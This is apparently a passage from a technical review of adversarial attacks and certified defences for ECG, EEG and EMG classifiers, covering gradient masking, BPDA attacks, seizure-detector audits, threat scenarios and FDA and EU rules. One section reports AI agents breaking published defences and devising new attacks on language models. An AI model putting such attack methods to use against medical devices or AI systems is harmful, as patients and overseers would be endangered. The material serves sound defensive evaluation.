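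Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, tested smoothing on the UCR collection of time-series datasets. Smoothing performed modestly and gave little assurance on datasets where the networks were already fragile. To enlarge the radius, they trained one network on noisy series with random samples blanked out. For each noisy copy, they averaged the network's predictions over a fixed set of such masks. This made the predictions vary less, so more copies received the same label. With convolutional and attention-based networks, the method clearly outperformed a single network and matched or exceeded a group of separately trained ones.

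No published study appears to report certified accuracy from smoothing on the standard ECG, EEG or EMG datasets.

### Does CPR match a proof?

Jia and Liao introduced CPR, short for Causal Physiological Representation Learning, in December 2025. They wanted robustness comparable to smoothing's from a single pass through the network. CPR models an ECG as

X = G(Z_c, Z_s),

where Z_c describes the shape of the heartbeat, including any signs of disease, and Z_s describes noise and other artefacts. If the diagnosis depends only on Z_c, a perturbation that affects only Z_s can't change it.

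Two encoders learn to extract these factors, guided by a mask that marks the P wave, the QRS complex and the T wave (the bump that follows as the lower chambers recover). Training makes Z_c and Z_s together reconstruct the ECG inside the mask, and Z_s alone reconstruct the rest. It also discourages overlap between the two factors and requires Z_c to remain intact when Z_s is replaced with that of another recording. Z_c must also stay the same under a one-step adversarial perturbation, so CPR includes a form of adversarial training that takes little computation.

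The table shows F1 scores on PTB-XL with and without smooth adversarial perturbations (SAP). Jia and Liao state no perturbation budget for these results.

| Method | Clean | Under SAP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Median filter | 0.796 | 0.541 |
| CardioDefense, a denoiser | 0.801 | 0.384 |
| Randomized smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 |
| Adversarial training on SAP | 0.795 | 0.712 |

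The claim that CPR matches certified robustness rests on CPR and the smoothed network both scoring 0.632. The smoothed network's score measures its performance under one attack, not its certified robustness. A certified result would give the share of ECGs whose radius exceeds a stated ε, and the paper reports no radius for either method. A stronger attack could lower both scores. A proof for smoothing would limit how far certified recordings could be affected, but CPR has no such limit.

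Adversarial training did better than both and needs only one pass at test time. It had the advantage of training on the kind of attack used in the test, so Jia and Liao label it an "oracle". The results for the two filtering methods fit the expectation that smooth perturbations pass through a denoiser. CardioDefense even made the network more vulnerable.

It is unclear how much the causal model contributes. In a separate comparison of CPR's components, an ordinary network with the mask scored 0.533 under SAP, no better than without the mask. A simpler way of separating the two factors scored 0.608, and full CPR scored 0.613. CPR kept some advantage on ECGs from another dataset, Chapman-Shaoxing, where it scored 0.437 under attack, compared with 0.392 for the ordinary network.

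The paper's appendix contains a proof of a much narrower claim. It treats the encoder as linear and argues that training drives every weight on samples outside the mask to zero, so changes to those samples have no effect. The proof does not cover perturbations of the heartbeat itself, where SAP also acts.

The argument also wrongly assumes that samples outside the mask can't affect the reconstruction error inside it. They can help the encoder predict what lies inside, for example by revealing the baseline on which a P wave sits. Training may then keep those weights because they reduce the error.

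### Lipschitz bounds

Certificates that need only one pass do exist. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe networks built from layers that each limit how much a change can grow. Together, the layers give a Lipschitz constant L for the whole network, so a perturbation δ moves the logits by at most L‖δ‖₂. If the winning logit leads the next one by a margin m, the output can't change as long as

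‖δ‖₂ < m / (√2 · L).

The factor √2 accounts for the worst case, in which the perturbation lowers the highest logit and raises the competing one by the same amount. L is fixed after training, and classifying the recording gives m, so the certificate requires almost no extra computation.

Finding a small enough L is difficult. The usual estimate multiplies together the largest amplification of each layer. This assumes that each layer most amplifies whatever the previous layer amplified most, which is rarely true.

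*When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) used this kind of estimate for EEGNet on BNCI2014001, where its clean accuracy was 59%. PGD lowered accuracy by 6 points with ε = 0.05 and by 26 points with ε = 0.25. These budgets are in standard deviations and probably in the ℓ2 norm, since ℓ∞ budgets of the same size would normally lower accuracy far more.

The check that passed confirms only that the outputs move by no more than Lε. This holds for any valid L, however large, and doesn't show whether the predicted class can change. The margin test does check this, and it certified no trials at any budget above zero. Bindra presents the result as a certificate that passes while accuracy collapses, but the certificate was correct and simply too loose to be useful. At ε = 0.05, the true robust accuracy could be anywhere from the certified 0% to the 54% that remained under PGD.

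A network designed for a tight bound does better. In the doctoral thesis *Robust Deep Learning Methods Inspired by Signal Processing Algorithms*, Neacșu (2023) trained networks to recognise gestures from EMG signals, using only weights that are zero or positive. For these networks, multiplying the weight matrices together and measuring the amplification of the product gives a valid bound that accounts for how the layers combine. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to keep this bound below a chosen limit.

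For seven gestures, the best version had a constant of 0.35 at 75% accuracy and 0.95 at 95%. The least effective training method in the comparison gave a constant of 350 million at 95% accuracy. Harder tasks need more sensitive networks. With 53 gestures, the best version's constant was 1.56 at 65% accuracy and 3.88 at 85%. Robustness also reduces accuracy. A seven-gesture network with a constant of 0.87 was 93.0% accurate, while the best conventional network reached 99.8%.

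These constants apply to the features the network classifies, not to the EMG signal itself. The software reduces each 250-millisecond window of the signal to eight numbers per channel, which gives the network 64 or 80 features. A guarantee in microvolts would also need a bound on how much the features can change per microvolt of change in the signal. No such bound exists if one of the features is a count, such as the number of times the signal crosses zero, because a tiny change in the signal can add a whole crossing.

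For ECGs, the Lipschitz limit in CASLCNet covers only the last part of the network and so provides no certificate for the recording.

### Formal verification

A verifier can examine the network around a particular recording instead of using one constant for all inputs. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, express this as minimising the correct class's lead over a rival across all perturbations within the budget. If the smallest lead is positive for every rival, no attack within the budget can succeed.

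Finding the exact minimum is too hard for large networks, so most verifiers compute a lower bound on it. The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the range of possible outputs for every neuron, layer by layer. For example, if a neuron computes 2a − b and the attacker can change a and b by up to 1 each, its output can change by up to 3.

The ranges soon become too wide, because intervals ignore how the neurons' values depend on each other. If a second neuron computes b − 2a, the sum of the two is always zero, but the intervals allow it to change by up to 6. Tighter methods describe each neuron with linear inequalities and solve them together. Exact methods have handled networks with up to about 100,000 neurons.

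*VNN* (2023) makes robustness easier to prove by producing "verification-friendly" networks. Its experiments include heartbeats from MIT-BIH and seizure detection on CHB-MIT. Verification succeeded for up to 76 times as many samples as with the original networks, though this maximum may not come from the medical data.

Wearables and implants often run a compressed copy of a larger network. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks*, prove a relation between two such networks. Their verifier feeds the same perturbed input to both and computes a lower limit on

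(lead of the correct class in network 1) − (lead of the correct class in network 2).

One verification method compares a compressed network with the original by measuring how far each scores the correct class above each rival class. If the compressed network's margin is larger for every rival class and every input within an ℓ∞ budget, it is right whenever the original is right. The method can succeed even when an attacker can fool both networks. It has been tested on MIT-BIH (ECG) and CHB-MIT (EEG). Such a proof could show that compression introduced no new errors around a given heartbeat, but it doesn't show that either network classifies the heartbeat correctly.

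The table shows what a search for certificates on these signals found.

| Method | ECG | EEG | EMG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | score under one attack, no radius | none found | none found |
| Lipschitz bound | part of a network only | certified no trials | bound on extracted features |
| Formal verification | MIT-BIH heartbeats | CHB-MIT seizure detection | none found |

No certificate seems to exist for an ECG or EEG foundation model, or for a P300 or SSVEP speller.

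### Shifts, drift and changes of shape

The ℓ2 norm does not depend on the order of the samples, so a smooth wave and random jitter can have the same norm. An ℓ2 ball is therefore a poor fit for body signals, because many harmless changes lie far outside it.

**Time shifts.** Starting a z-scored recording of n samples slightly later changes it by an ℓ2 distance of about √(2n(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the original and shifted signals. For 9,000 samples and a correlation of 0.99, this distance is 13.4, or 23 times the certified radius of 0.58. Such large changes can have little effect on accuracy. In Bindra's tests, shifting the EEG by 32 samples lowered EEGNet's accuracy by less than 2 points, while a PGD perturbation with a probably far smaller ℓ2 distance lowered it by 26 points.

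A slow, sinusoidal baseline drift with an amplitude of 100 µV has an ℓ2 norm of about 34 standard deviations, which is 58 times the certified radius. The certificate covers such a drift only up to an amplitude of about 1.7 µV.

A larger ball can include ECGs that need a different diagnosis. A P wave 100 µV high and 100 milliseconds long has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.9. A ball of radius 4.7, large enough to cover the full perturbation budget of Han and colleagues, would also contain ECGs with six P waves erased. If the diagnosis depends on those beats, the network should change its answer, and a certificate guaranteeing the same answer would do harm.

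Robustness to some of these changes can be proved without a ball. Z-scoring exactly cancels any constant offset or uniform change in amplification. A filter that completely removes the lowest frequencies makes the network immune to drift at those frequencies, however large. A recording sampled at 300 Hz has only 301 possible whole-sample shifts of up to half a second either way, so a developer can test them all.

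Smooth changes of shape are harder, but smoothing can use other kinds of noise. Anderson and colleagues describe versions that certify regions wider in some directions than in others. If the noise has a covariance matrix Σ, the condition becomes

√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) < Φ⁻¹(p).

Adding slow, wave-like noise to an ECG would therefore certify the classifier against larger smooth perturbations but smaller jagged ones. Another version uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far parts of one signal have to move to match another and so suits small shifts in time. This version was developed for images and would need adapting to voltages, which can be negative.

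Dong and colleagues mention a third approach, by Doppa and colleagues, which combines smoothing with statistical features of the series, such as its mean and variance. A limit on those features allows changes that an ℓ2 ball would exclude, but two ECGs with the same mean and variance can show different rhythms. No published study seems to have used any of these three approaches to certify an ECG or EEG classifier.

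## How far can the reported robustness figures be trusted?

Most robustness figures for these signals are upper limits, because stronger attacks could lower them. Of ten ECG and EEG defences sorted below by the strength of their tests, two were tested against a standard suite of strong attacks, and none against an attack designed around its mechanism. Some tests also used recordings from people who were in the training data, or networks that were barely more accurate than guessing.

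### Gradient masking

FGSM and PGD need a useful gradient. In gradient masking, a defence hides the gradient but leaves the decision boundary where it was, so both attacks fail even though the network is as easy to fool as before.

The linear ECG classifier with 9,000 samples and weights of 0.001 per microvolt gives one recording a score of −20. If software rounds every sample to the nearest multiple of 20 µV before classification, a tiny change to a sample almost never alters its rounded value, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero. FGSM multiplies ε by the sign of zero and returns the ECG unchanged, so the measured robust accuracy equals the clean accuracy.

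An attacker who knows about the rounding leaves it out when computing the gradient, then adds or subtracts 10 µV according to the sign of each weight. The rounding barely weakens this perturbation, so the score still rises by about 90 and the decision changes. This is a simple case of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence in the forward pass but replaces any step that lacks a useful gradient with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

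Masking can also happen by accident. If an ECG with atrial fibrillation has a score of +20, its probability of fibrillation is 0.999999998, which rounds to exactly 1 in single precision. The usual loss then has a gradient of zero, so FGSM leaves the ECG unchanged, although a change of just over 2 µV per sample would reverse the decision. Multiplying all the weights and the constant b by ten changes no decisions but makes this failure more common.

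Warning signs of gradient masking or a badly tuned attack include a larger perturbation budget doing less damage than a smaller one, and random noise doing more damage than PGD at the same amplitude. Results for the ECG network CASLCNet also raise this concern, because PGD did not reduce its accuracy at a budget where MI-FGSM lowered it by 24 points.

Accuracy that rises under attack is another warning sign. Chowdhury and Hossain report such a rise for their "robust model" and credit the spectrogram images, consistent training and the averaging of several networks. None of these explains why a perturbation would help. They also cite a network by Aissa and colleagues that scored 99.92% under FGSM on BNCI2014001, a dataset on which well-tuned decoders usually score far lower even without an attack.

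### What happened to image defences

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed image defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Researchers usually broke them eight to thirteen at a time, because breaking a single defence is no longer considered a research contribution.

The same happened with diffusion-based purification. Computing the exact gradient through hundreds of denoising steps takes too much memory, so early evaluations used BPDA or a numerical approximation. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* instead computed gradients through a shortened denoising process and averaged them over the random noise. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, under ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255. DISCO purifies inputs without a diffusion model.

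| Defence | Under BPDA | Under attacks with direct gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81 | 47 |
| GDMP | 76 | 24 |
| ADP | 67 | 33 |
| DISCO | 47 | 0 |

Another defence, SODEF, seemed to raise a classifier's robust accuracy from 54% to 58%. When the attack used direct gradients, robust accuracy was 49%, so the defence had made the classifier less robust.

A standard suite of attacks can still overstate robustness. DiffPure kept 64% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 47% under PGD averaged over the noise. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 points compared with earlier attacks. Purification can create a computation thousands of layers deep, in which the gradient from the final classification vanishes or explodes. Their attack adds a second objective at intermediate steps, pushing each partly denoised image away from its noisy counterpart,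 so that useful gradients have a shorter path.

### The strongest attack each defence faced

The table sorts ten defences against computed perturbations, with the three EEG detectors from Chen and Wu's comparison counted as one. AutoAttack combines four attacks: two self-tuning versions of PGD; one that searches for the nearest decision boundary; and Square, which only queries the network and so doesn't depend on gradients.

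| Strongest attack | Defences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | Chowdhury and Hossain's small EEG network; Aissa and colleagues' EEG network | 2 of 10 |
| Many steps (PGD, SAP, MI-FGSM or Carlini-Wagner) | Adversarial distillation, noise-to-signal penalty, decorrelated networks, CASLCNet and CPR for ECG; detectors for EEG | 6 of 10 |
| Standard suite (AutoAttack) | ABAT and SAFE for EEG | 2 of 10 |
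| Attack designed around the defence | None | 0 of 10 |

The shares apply only to these ten, not to the whole field. The empty last row matters less for adversarial distillation and the noise-to-signal penalty, because both produce an ordinary network whose gradients PGD already uses.

It matters more for several other defences. The tests did not include attacks that evade the detectors, make the decorrelated networks agree or exploit SAFE's normalisation. The ABAT experiments added the perturbation after alignment, but an attacker could alter the raw EEG, which would also change the alignment.

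Within those limits, the ABAT results look sound. For EEGNet on BNCI2014001 with ε = 0.05, *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy* reports balanced accuracies of 53.2% under FGSM and PGD and 53.0% under AutoAttack. Aligned EEGNet with ordinary training scored 20.0% under FGSM, 19.0% under PGD and 18.5% under AutoAttack. Since AutoAttack includes an attack that needs no gradients, gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gain. The similar scores across attacks also suggest that single-step FGSM is nearly as strong as the other two when perturbations are this small, but the experiments did not test ε above 0.05.

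The black-box results for SAFE are weaker evidence. Jia and colleagues stress that SAFE's performance barely drops under black-box attacks and that attackers seldom have the complete model. But on the six-class dataset, EEGNet with local normalisation alone resists black-box attacks nearly as well, yet remains vulnerable to white-box attacks with smaller perturbation budgets. Perturbations that damage this model therefore exist within the black-box budget, but the black-box attacks failed to find them. One possible reason is that each prediction depends on the other trials in the batch, which makes the attacker's queries less informative. Federated training also sends most of the shared parameters to every participant, so a malicious participant would have close to white-box access.

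### The same ε, different budgets

Two tests with ε = 0.05 can allow very different attacks. Suppose two neighbouring electrodes record signals that each have a standard deviation of 10 µV, and the correlation between them is 0.98. With a budget of 0.05 standard deviations, an attacker can change each signal by up to 0.5 µV, in the same direction or in opposite directions.

Euclidean alignment shrinks the signal the two electrodes share and amplifies the difference between them until the two components have the same variance. If the perturbation limit of 0.05 applies after alignment, as it does in the ABAT and SAFE experiments, the attacker can change both signals by up to 0.70 µV in the same direction but by only 0.07 µV in opposite directions. Decoders of imagined movements rely on differences between electrodes, so the 0.07 µV limit probably matters more.

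Alignment can raise or lower the score under attack. Under AutoAttack with ε = 0.05, EEGNet with ordinary training scored 0.9% without alignment and 18.5% with it on BNCI2014001. On a six-class dataset, it scored 1.4% without alignment and 0.03% with it. Each comparison changes both the network and what the attacker is allowed to do.

*RobustSeiz* measures ε in yet another unit, the standard deviation of each channel within the current window. The same ε therefore allows a larger change in microvolts during a seizure, when voltages are usually higher.

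Testing a defence only against perturbations limited in one norm also leaves other kinds of attack untested. Chowdhury and Hossain describe SAGA, an attack by Feng and colleagues that changes only 5% of the EEG data, on a few channels and at a few moments, and lowers accuracy by an average of 77%. A defence tested only with small changes to every sample may offer little protection against SAGA.

### Familiar people and weak decoders

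Robust accuracies from the ABAT and SAFE papers are not comparable, even for the same network, dataset and ε, because the papers split the data differently. The ABAT experiments trained and tested EEGNet on recordings from the same person on different days, while the SAFE experiments tested it on people outside the training data. With alignment and ordinary training, EEGNet scored 69.8% on BNCI2014001 in the ABAT experiments and 50.8% in the SAFE experiments.

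The benefit of adversarial training also depended on whether the people tested were familiar or new. Light adversarial training raised the aligned network's clean accuracy from 69.8% to 73.3% for familiar people, but adversarial training made almost no difference for new people.

Testing on people who are also in the training data is reasonable for a device that each user calibrates, but misleading when all of a person's data has the same label. Chowdhury and Hossain's second dataset contains EEG from 15 patients with depression, labelled by whether magnetic stimulation later helped them. They cut the recordings into two-second windows and describe using 90% of each patient's data for training and 10% for testing. A network could classify every test window correctly by recognising the patient. An attack on such a network would measure how hard it is to disguise a patient, and would be weak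 evidence about predicting treatment response. Randomly dividing the heartbeats in MIT-BIH's 48 recordings between training and test sets creates a similar risk.

Some decoders also perform so poorly without an attack that a small drop in accuracy under attack is not evidence of robustness. On the six-class dataset, DeepCNN without alignment or adversarial training scored 22% on clean EEG, where guessing gives 17%. On one of the SAFE datasets, which has two classes, all 15 methods scored 55% or less for one of the 14 people.

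### Scoring whole seizures

Most attack studies score short windows one at a time, but a neurologist needs to know whether a detector caught the seizure, how soon, and how many false alarms it raised. *RobustSeiz*, a September 2026 audit by Mohammadi and Zarei of Sharif University of Technology, measures these. It counts an alarm as correct if it overlaps the period from 30 seconds before a seizure starts to 60 seconds after it ends.

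They audited four detectors:

- **SeizureTransformer**, with 44 million parameters, won a 2025 seizure-detection challenge.
- **EEGNet**, which they trained themselves, has 1,649 parameters.
- **EEGWaveNet** is a group of five networks that vote.
- **EventNet** predicts the centre and length of each seizure.

Mohammadi and Zarei tested detectors on recordings from Temple University Hospital (TUSZ, 43 people), Siena (14 people) and CHB-MIT (23 people). They paired a detector with a dataset only if the detector's developers had not used any of that dataset's recordings and the electrode layout could be converted exactly, which left eight of the twelve possible pairs. They tested each pair with 17 changes to the recording equipment, 13 kinds of noise and artefact, and six FGSM attacks, which either suppressed or provoked alarms, with ε = 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10.

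The table gives F1 scores.

| Detector | Dataset | Clean, per second | Clean, per seizure | Worst with noise or equipment changes | Worst with FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EventNet | TUSZ | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| SeizureTransformer | TUSZ | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| EEGNet | TUSZ | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EEGWaveNet | TUSZ | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| EEGNet | Siena | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
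| EventNet | Siena | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| EEGNet | CHB-MIT | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| EEGWaveNet | Siena | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

White noise with a hundredth of the signal's power lowered F1 by at most 0.03. Slow noise of up to 200 µV, imitating a poor electrode contact, did far more damage. On TUSZ, it cut SeizureTransformer's sensitivity from 57% to 6%. It also cut false alarms to 4% of their usual rate, so staff would notice only that the monitor sounded less often.

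The cause lies in the normalisation. SeizureTransformer and EEGNet divide each channel by its standard deviation, which the slow noise inflates. If the EEG has a standard deviation of σₛ and the noise σₙ, the EEG reaches the network multiplied by

1/√(1 + σₙ²/σₛ²).

Later filters remove most of the noise but don't restore the EEG's amplitude. In 12 TUSZ recordings, the median scaling factor at 200 µV was 0.27 for SeizureTransformer and 0.15 for EEGNet. EventNet, which doesn't normalise, also lost sensitivity, so normalisation is not the only cause of the loss.

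FGSM caused a meaningful loss of F1 in 32 of 48 tests, compared with 57 of 240 for noise and equipment changes. With ε = 0.05, suppressing alarms on TUSZ lowered EEGNet's sensitivity from 58% to 2%. It also raised the median delay of SeizureTransformer's remaining detections from 9 to 71 seconds. Provoking alarms increased EEGNet's false alarms on Siena up to 34-fold. Event scoring counted some provoked alarms as correct even though they began minutes before a seizure.

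The FGSM figures understate the worst case. Suppression lowered SeizureTransformer's F1 by 0.56 with ε = 0.05 but by only 0.51 with ε = 0.10, so the single step missed more damaging perturbations within the larger limit. Mohammadi and Zarei had implemented many-step attacks but postponed running them because they take about eight times as much computing. They also warn that EEGWaveNet may look robust because its majority vote masks the gradient and because its F1 was already low before the attack.

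In another respect, the test may favour the attacker. EEGNet and EEGWaveNet process four-second windows that start one second apart, so most samples appear in four windows. The audit perturbs the windows after the detector has split the recording, apparently each on its own. The same moment of EEG could then have four different values, which is impossible in a single recording. An attack on the whole recording would need one perturbation that works in all the overlapping windows.

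### Can AI agents do the checking?

AI agents can already break some published image defences without human help. *AutoAdvExBench* gives an agent a description of a defence and its code, and asks for a program that produces adversarial images. The benchmark has 51 implementations from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises and 37% of the research defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the research defences, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents probably do better. In *Claudini* (2026), agents also designed new white-box attack algorithms that outperformed existing ones against language models.

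No published study seems to have used an AI agent to attack a defence for ECG, EEG or EMG. Missing or outdated code may be an obstacle. Carlini and colleagues found 211 suitable image-defence papers with public code but could get only 46 of them to run. The code for ABAT, an EEG defence, is public and includes the preprocessing, so an agent could start by attacking the raw EEG before alignment.

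## What is the risk in clinics and neurotechnology, and what do the rules require?

Those who profit from a diagnosis and already hold the signal file, such as a clinic making a false insurance claim, have the clearest motive to alter it. Most other attackers could do the same damage more easily with a cruder method. Neither US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance nor the EU's AI Act requires a specific test against adversarial examples or sets a minimum level of robustness for models. Digital signatures can expose changes to stored recordings, but not false signals that enter at the electrodes.

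### Insurance claims and clinical trials

Han and colleagues name both as possible targets. A clinic that wants an insurer to pay for treating atrial fibrillation has the patient's ECG and can change every sample. Learning how the insurer's software responds is harder. Lam and colleagues' boundary attack took more than 31,000 queries per ECG, more than any clinic could submit as claims. But if the insurer uses a commercial product, the clinic could buy a copy and query it in private.

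If a clinic perturbs a normal ECG so that software classifies it as fibrillation, the trace still looks normal to a cardiologist, and a human auditor would see that it doesn't support the claim. A genuine fibrillation ECG from another patient would pass that audit, unless the auditor compared it with earlier recordings from the patient named in the claim. The main advantage of the perturbation is that the auditor would probably blame the software rather than the clinic.

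In a drug trial, someone might want the software to miss episodes of fibrillation that the drug causes. If the trial is blinded, they don't know who received the drug, but they could hide the side effect by altering everyone's ECGs. Editing the table of results would be simpler, but an auditor who reran the software on the recordings would notice the change. If the recordings themselves had been altered, rerunning the software would give the same wrong results. Cardiologists who read the traces themselves would still see the fibrillation.

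### Home monitors and the cloud

A stranger gains little from making a home monitor misread one ECG. The wearer may gain more. For example, a pilot who could lose their licence over an arrhythmia might want a false normal reading, but could get one more simply by asking a healthy friend to wear the monitor.

An attacker who breaks into the cloud service that classifies the recordings can affect many patients at once. *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies* (Chase, Coley and colleagues, 2026) cites a ransomware attack on the cloud services of Elekta, a maker of radiotherapy equipment, that affected cancer treatment at more than 170 facilities. The paper also points out that manufacturers can struggle to test the security of cloud services that other companies run.

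Someone with that much access could change the stored diagnoses directly. Perturbing the ECGs would take more work but be harder to trace, because rerunning the classifier would give the same wrong answer. Clinicians can't read every consumer ECG, so the error might last until the patient had an ECG elsewhere.

### Implants that act on their own readings

An implanted defibrillator delivers a shock when it detects a dangerous heart rhythm, and a responsive neurostimulator sends a pulse to stop a seizure when it detects the brain activity that precedes one. Both act without a clinician checking first, so a wrong reading can harm the patient immediately.

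The likely attacker is someone who wants to hurt a particular person and, judging by the *Ghost Talk* experiments, would have to get very close to them. Plain radio interference was enough to disrupt the implants in those experiments, so a computed perturbation would add little. An attacker could also change the implant's settings, rather than its readings, through the wireless link that clinicians use to program it.

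### Spellers, wheelchairs and workload monitors

Someone who controlled a paralysed person's EEG speller could make them appear to approve a bank transfer or a new will. Malware on the speller's computer could type the words without altering the EEG signal. The user would see the wrong letters but might have no other way to report them. If the patient can still move their eyes, a carer could confirm important messages by asking yes-or-no questions that the patient answers with eye movements.

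A person steering a wheelchair by EEG notices a wrong turn at once, though perhaps too late to avoid a collision. An obstacle sensor that can stop the chair regardless of the EEG decoder's output would help against both attacks and the decoder's ordinary errors, which are far more common.

Errors are harder to notice when a system uses EEG to monitor someone. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* describes air traffic systems that estimate a controller's mental workload from EEG and trigger automation when the load is too high. If an attacker made an overloaded controller appear relaxed, the automation would not start, and nobody would see a wrong command.

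### Wristbands and prostheses

An attacker has little to gain from attacking a prosthetic hand except harming its user, and a simple radio jammer might be enough to disrupt the hand. An EMG wristband that controls a computer is a more tempting target because one false gesture could confirm a payment. But the attacker would have to produce the gesture at exactly the right moment, and malware on the computer could confirm the payment without any gesture.

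A motion sensor would make such attacks harder. Combining one with EMG can also make prostheses more effective, efficient and satisfying to use, according to a survey by Park and Zahabi that the review cites.

### Is the threat urgent or remote?

In their review, Dongrui Wu and colleagues argue that researchers have paid too little attention to these vulnerabilities, and that attacks could cause injury or death. The slow replacement of medical equipment strengthens their argument. Chase and colleagues note that large devices typically have long lifetimes and may run outdated software, so a model sold today may face attacks not yet invented.

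There are also good reasons to consider the threat remote. Chase and colleagues found that manufacturers and hospitals are very careful about using AI in roles that directly involve treatment. Of the 1,357 entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices in September 2025, 1,039 were for radiology and only 130 for cardiovascular medicine. Computed perturbations performed poorly on real hardware in the experiment by Ono and colleagues.

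Criminals already have effective ways to disrupt hospitals. As background to its guidance, FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) cites the WannaCry ransomware, which hit hospitals and medical devices around the world, and a 2020 attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients. Criminals using ransomware make money by making systems unusable, and they don't need to know anything about a neural network to do it.

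Incident reports are a poor guide to how often attackers use adversarial perturbations, because a misreading caused by one looks like an ordinary error. A hospital that discovers a misread ECG has little reason to suspect that someone altered the file, and usually has no unaltered copy to compare it with.

The case for acting urgently against adversarial attacks is strongest where software makes decisions about money and nobody looks at the recording. Attacks on implants, wheelchairs and prostheses could do more harm, but for these devices, cruder attacks are a more pressing problem than adversarial examples.

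### What FDA recommends

The FDA's current cybersecurity guidance, issued on 3 February 2026, is not binding, but it explains how manufacturers can meet the binding requirements of Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. That section covers "cyber devices", broadly those with software that can connect to the internet. Their manufacturers must provide security updates, list the software components and have processes that give reasonable assurance of security.

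The recommended tests include fuzz testing, which feeds malformed or unexpected inputs to the software, and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. Neither necessarily covers adversarial examples. An adversarial ECG has the correct file format and plausible voltages, so ordinary fuzz testing isn't designed to include it. The guidance also recommends testing the defences against every threat the manufacturer has identified, which would cover adversarial examples only if the manufacturer had identified them.

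FDA lists "a change to an algorithm" as an example of a change unlikely to affect cybersecurity, provided the software's architecture, structure and connections stay the same. Manufacturers can submit less documentation for such changes. Retraining a neural network could fit that description, even though it can make the network easier to fool or introduce a backdoor.

A second FDA document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), deals with AI directly. It was still a draft in July 2026, and the final version is on the B-list of FDA's guidance agenda, below the A-list priorities. The draft lists adversarial examples among the risks, under the name "model evasion". As in the general guidance, FDA asks for at least fuzz testing and penetration testing.

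The draft suggests that manufacturers consider adversarial training against evasion and check that inputs match expected patterns. It also asks them to explain how they handle any loss of accuracy, which is sensible because adversarial training reduces accuracy on some ECGs and EEGs. Input checks would probably miss smooth perturbations. The draft also lists adversarial training as a measure against poisoned training data, although the technique isn't designed to stop that threat.

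Manufacturers can also use *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning* (2025), a report by AAMI, a US association for medical instrumentation. The report covers threats from data collection to maintenance. The FDA added it to its list of recognised standards on 19 February 2026, according to Arnett (2026). Using a recognised standard is voluntary.

FDA may ask for more than these documents suggest. In *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the law firm Hogan Lovells reports a "dramatic increase" in security questions about AI devices, including some that never connect to the internet and have only a USB port. The firm's examples concern data management, poisoning and access to personal data, not evasion.

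### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 15 of the AI Act is binding, but it does not yet apply to medical devices. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The systems must also have, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples and poisoned training data.

The article doesn't specify an attack, a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy. Manufacturers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but they don't have to state its accuracy under attack. The article leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the European Commission is to encourage. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues identify shortcomings in these provisions and offer their analysis as a basis for standards and benchmarks.

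In July 2026, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the law firm Freshfields, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

Even then, Article 15 may not apply in full. An amendment reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu allows the Commission to limit some of the act's requirements where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules. In December 2025, it had also proposed making medical-device law the main framework for these products, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

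Some neurotechnology falls outside medical-device law. For example, a wristband that only controls a computer may not count as a medical device. UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025, but it does not bind governments or manufacturers, so it cannot make any test compulsory.

### Signed recordings and secure links

Han and colleagues call for guarantees that nobody has tampered with the data between the recording device and the final analysis. A digital signature can provide much of this protection:

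1. The device computes a hash of the recording, a short string of bits that changes unpredictably if any sample changes.
2. It signs the hash with a private key stored on the device and attaches the signature to the file.
3. Before classifying the recording, the receiving software computes the hash again and checks the signature with the matching public key.

If someone changes even one sample by 1 µV after the device has signed the file, the signature check fails. The protection therefore works regardless of the perturbation's size or the type of attack, and it doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy. A common type of signature adds only 64 bytes to a 30-second ECG, which takes up 18,000 bytes at 300 Hz and two bytes per sample.

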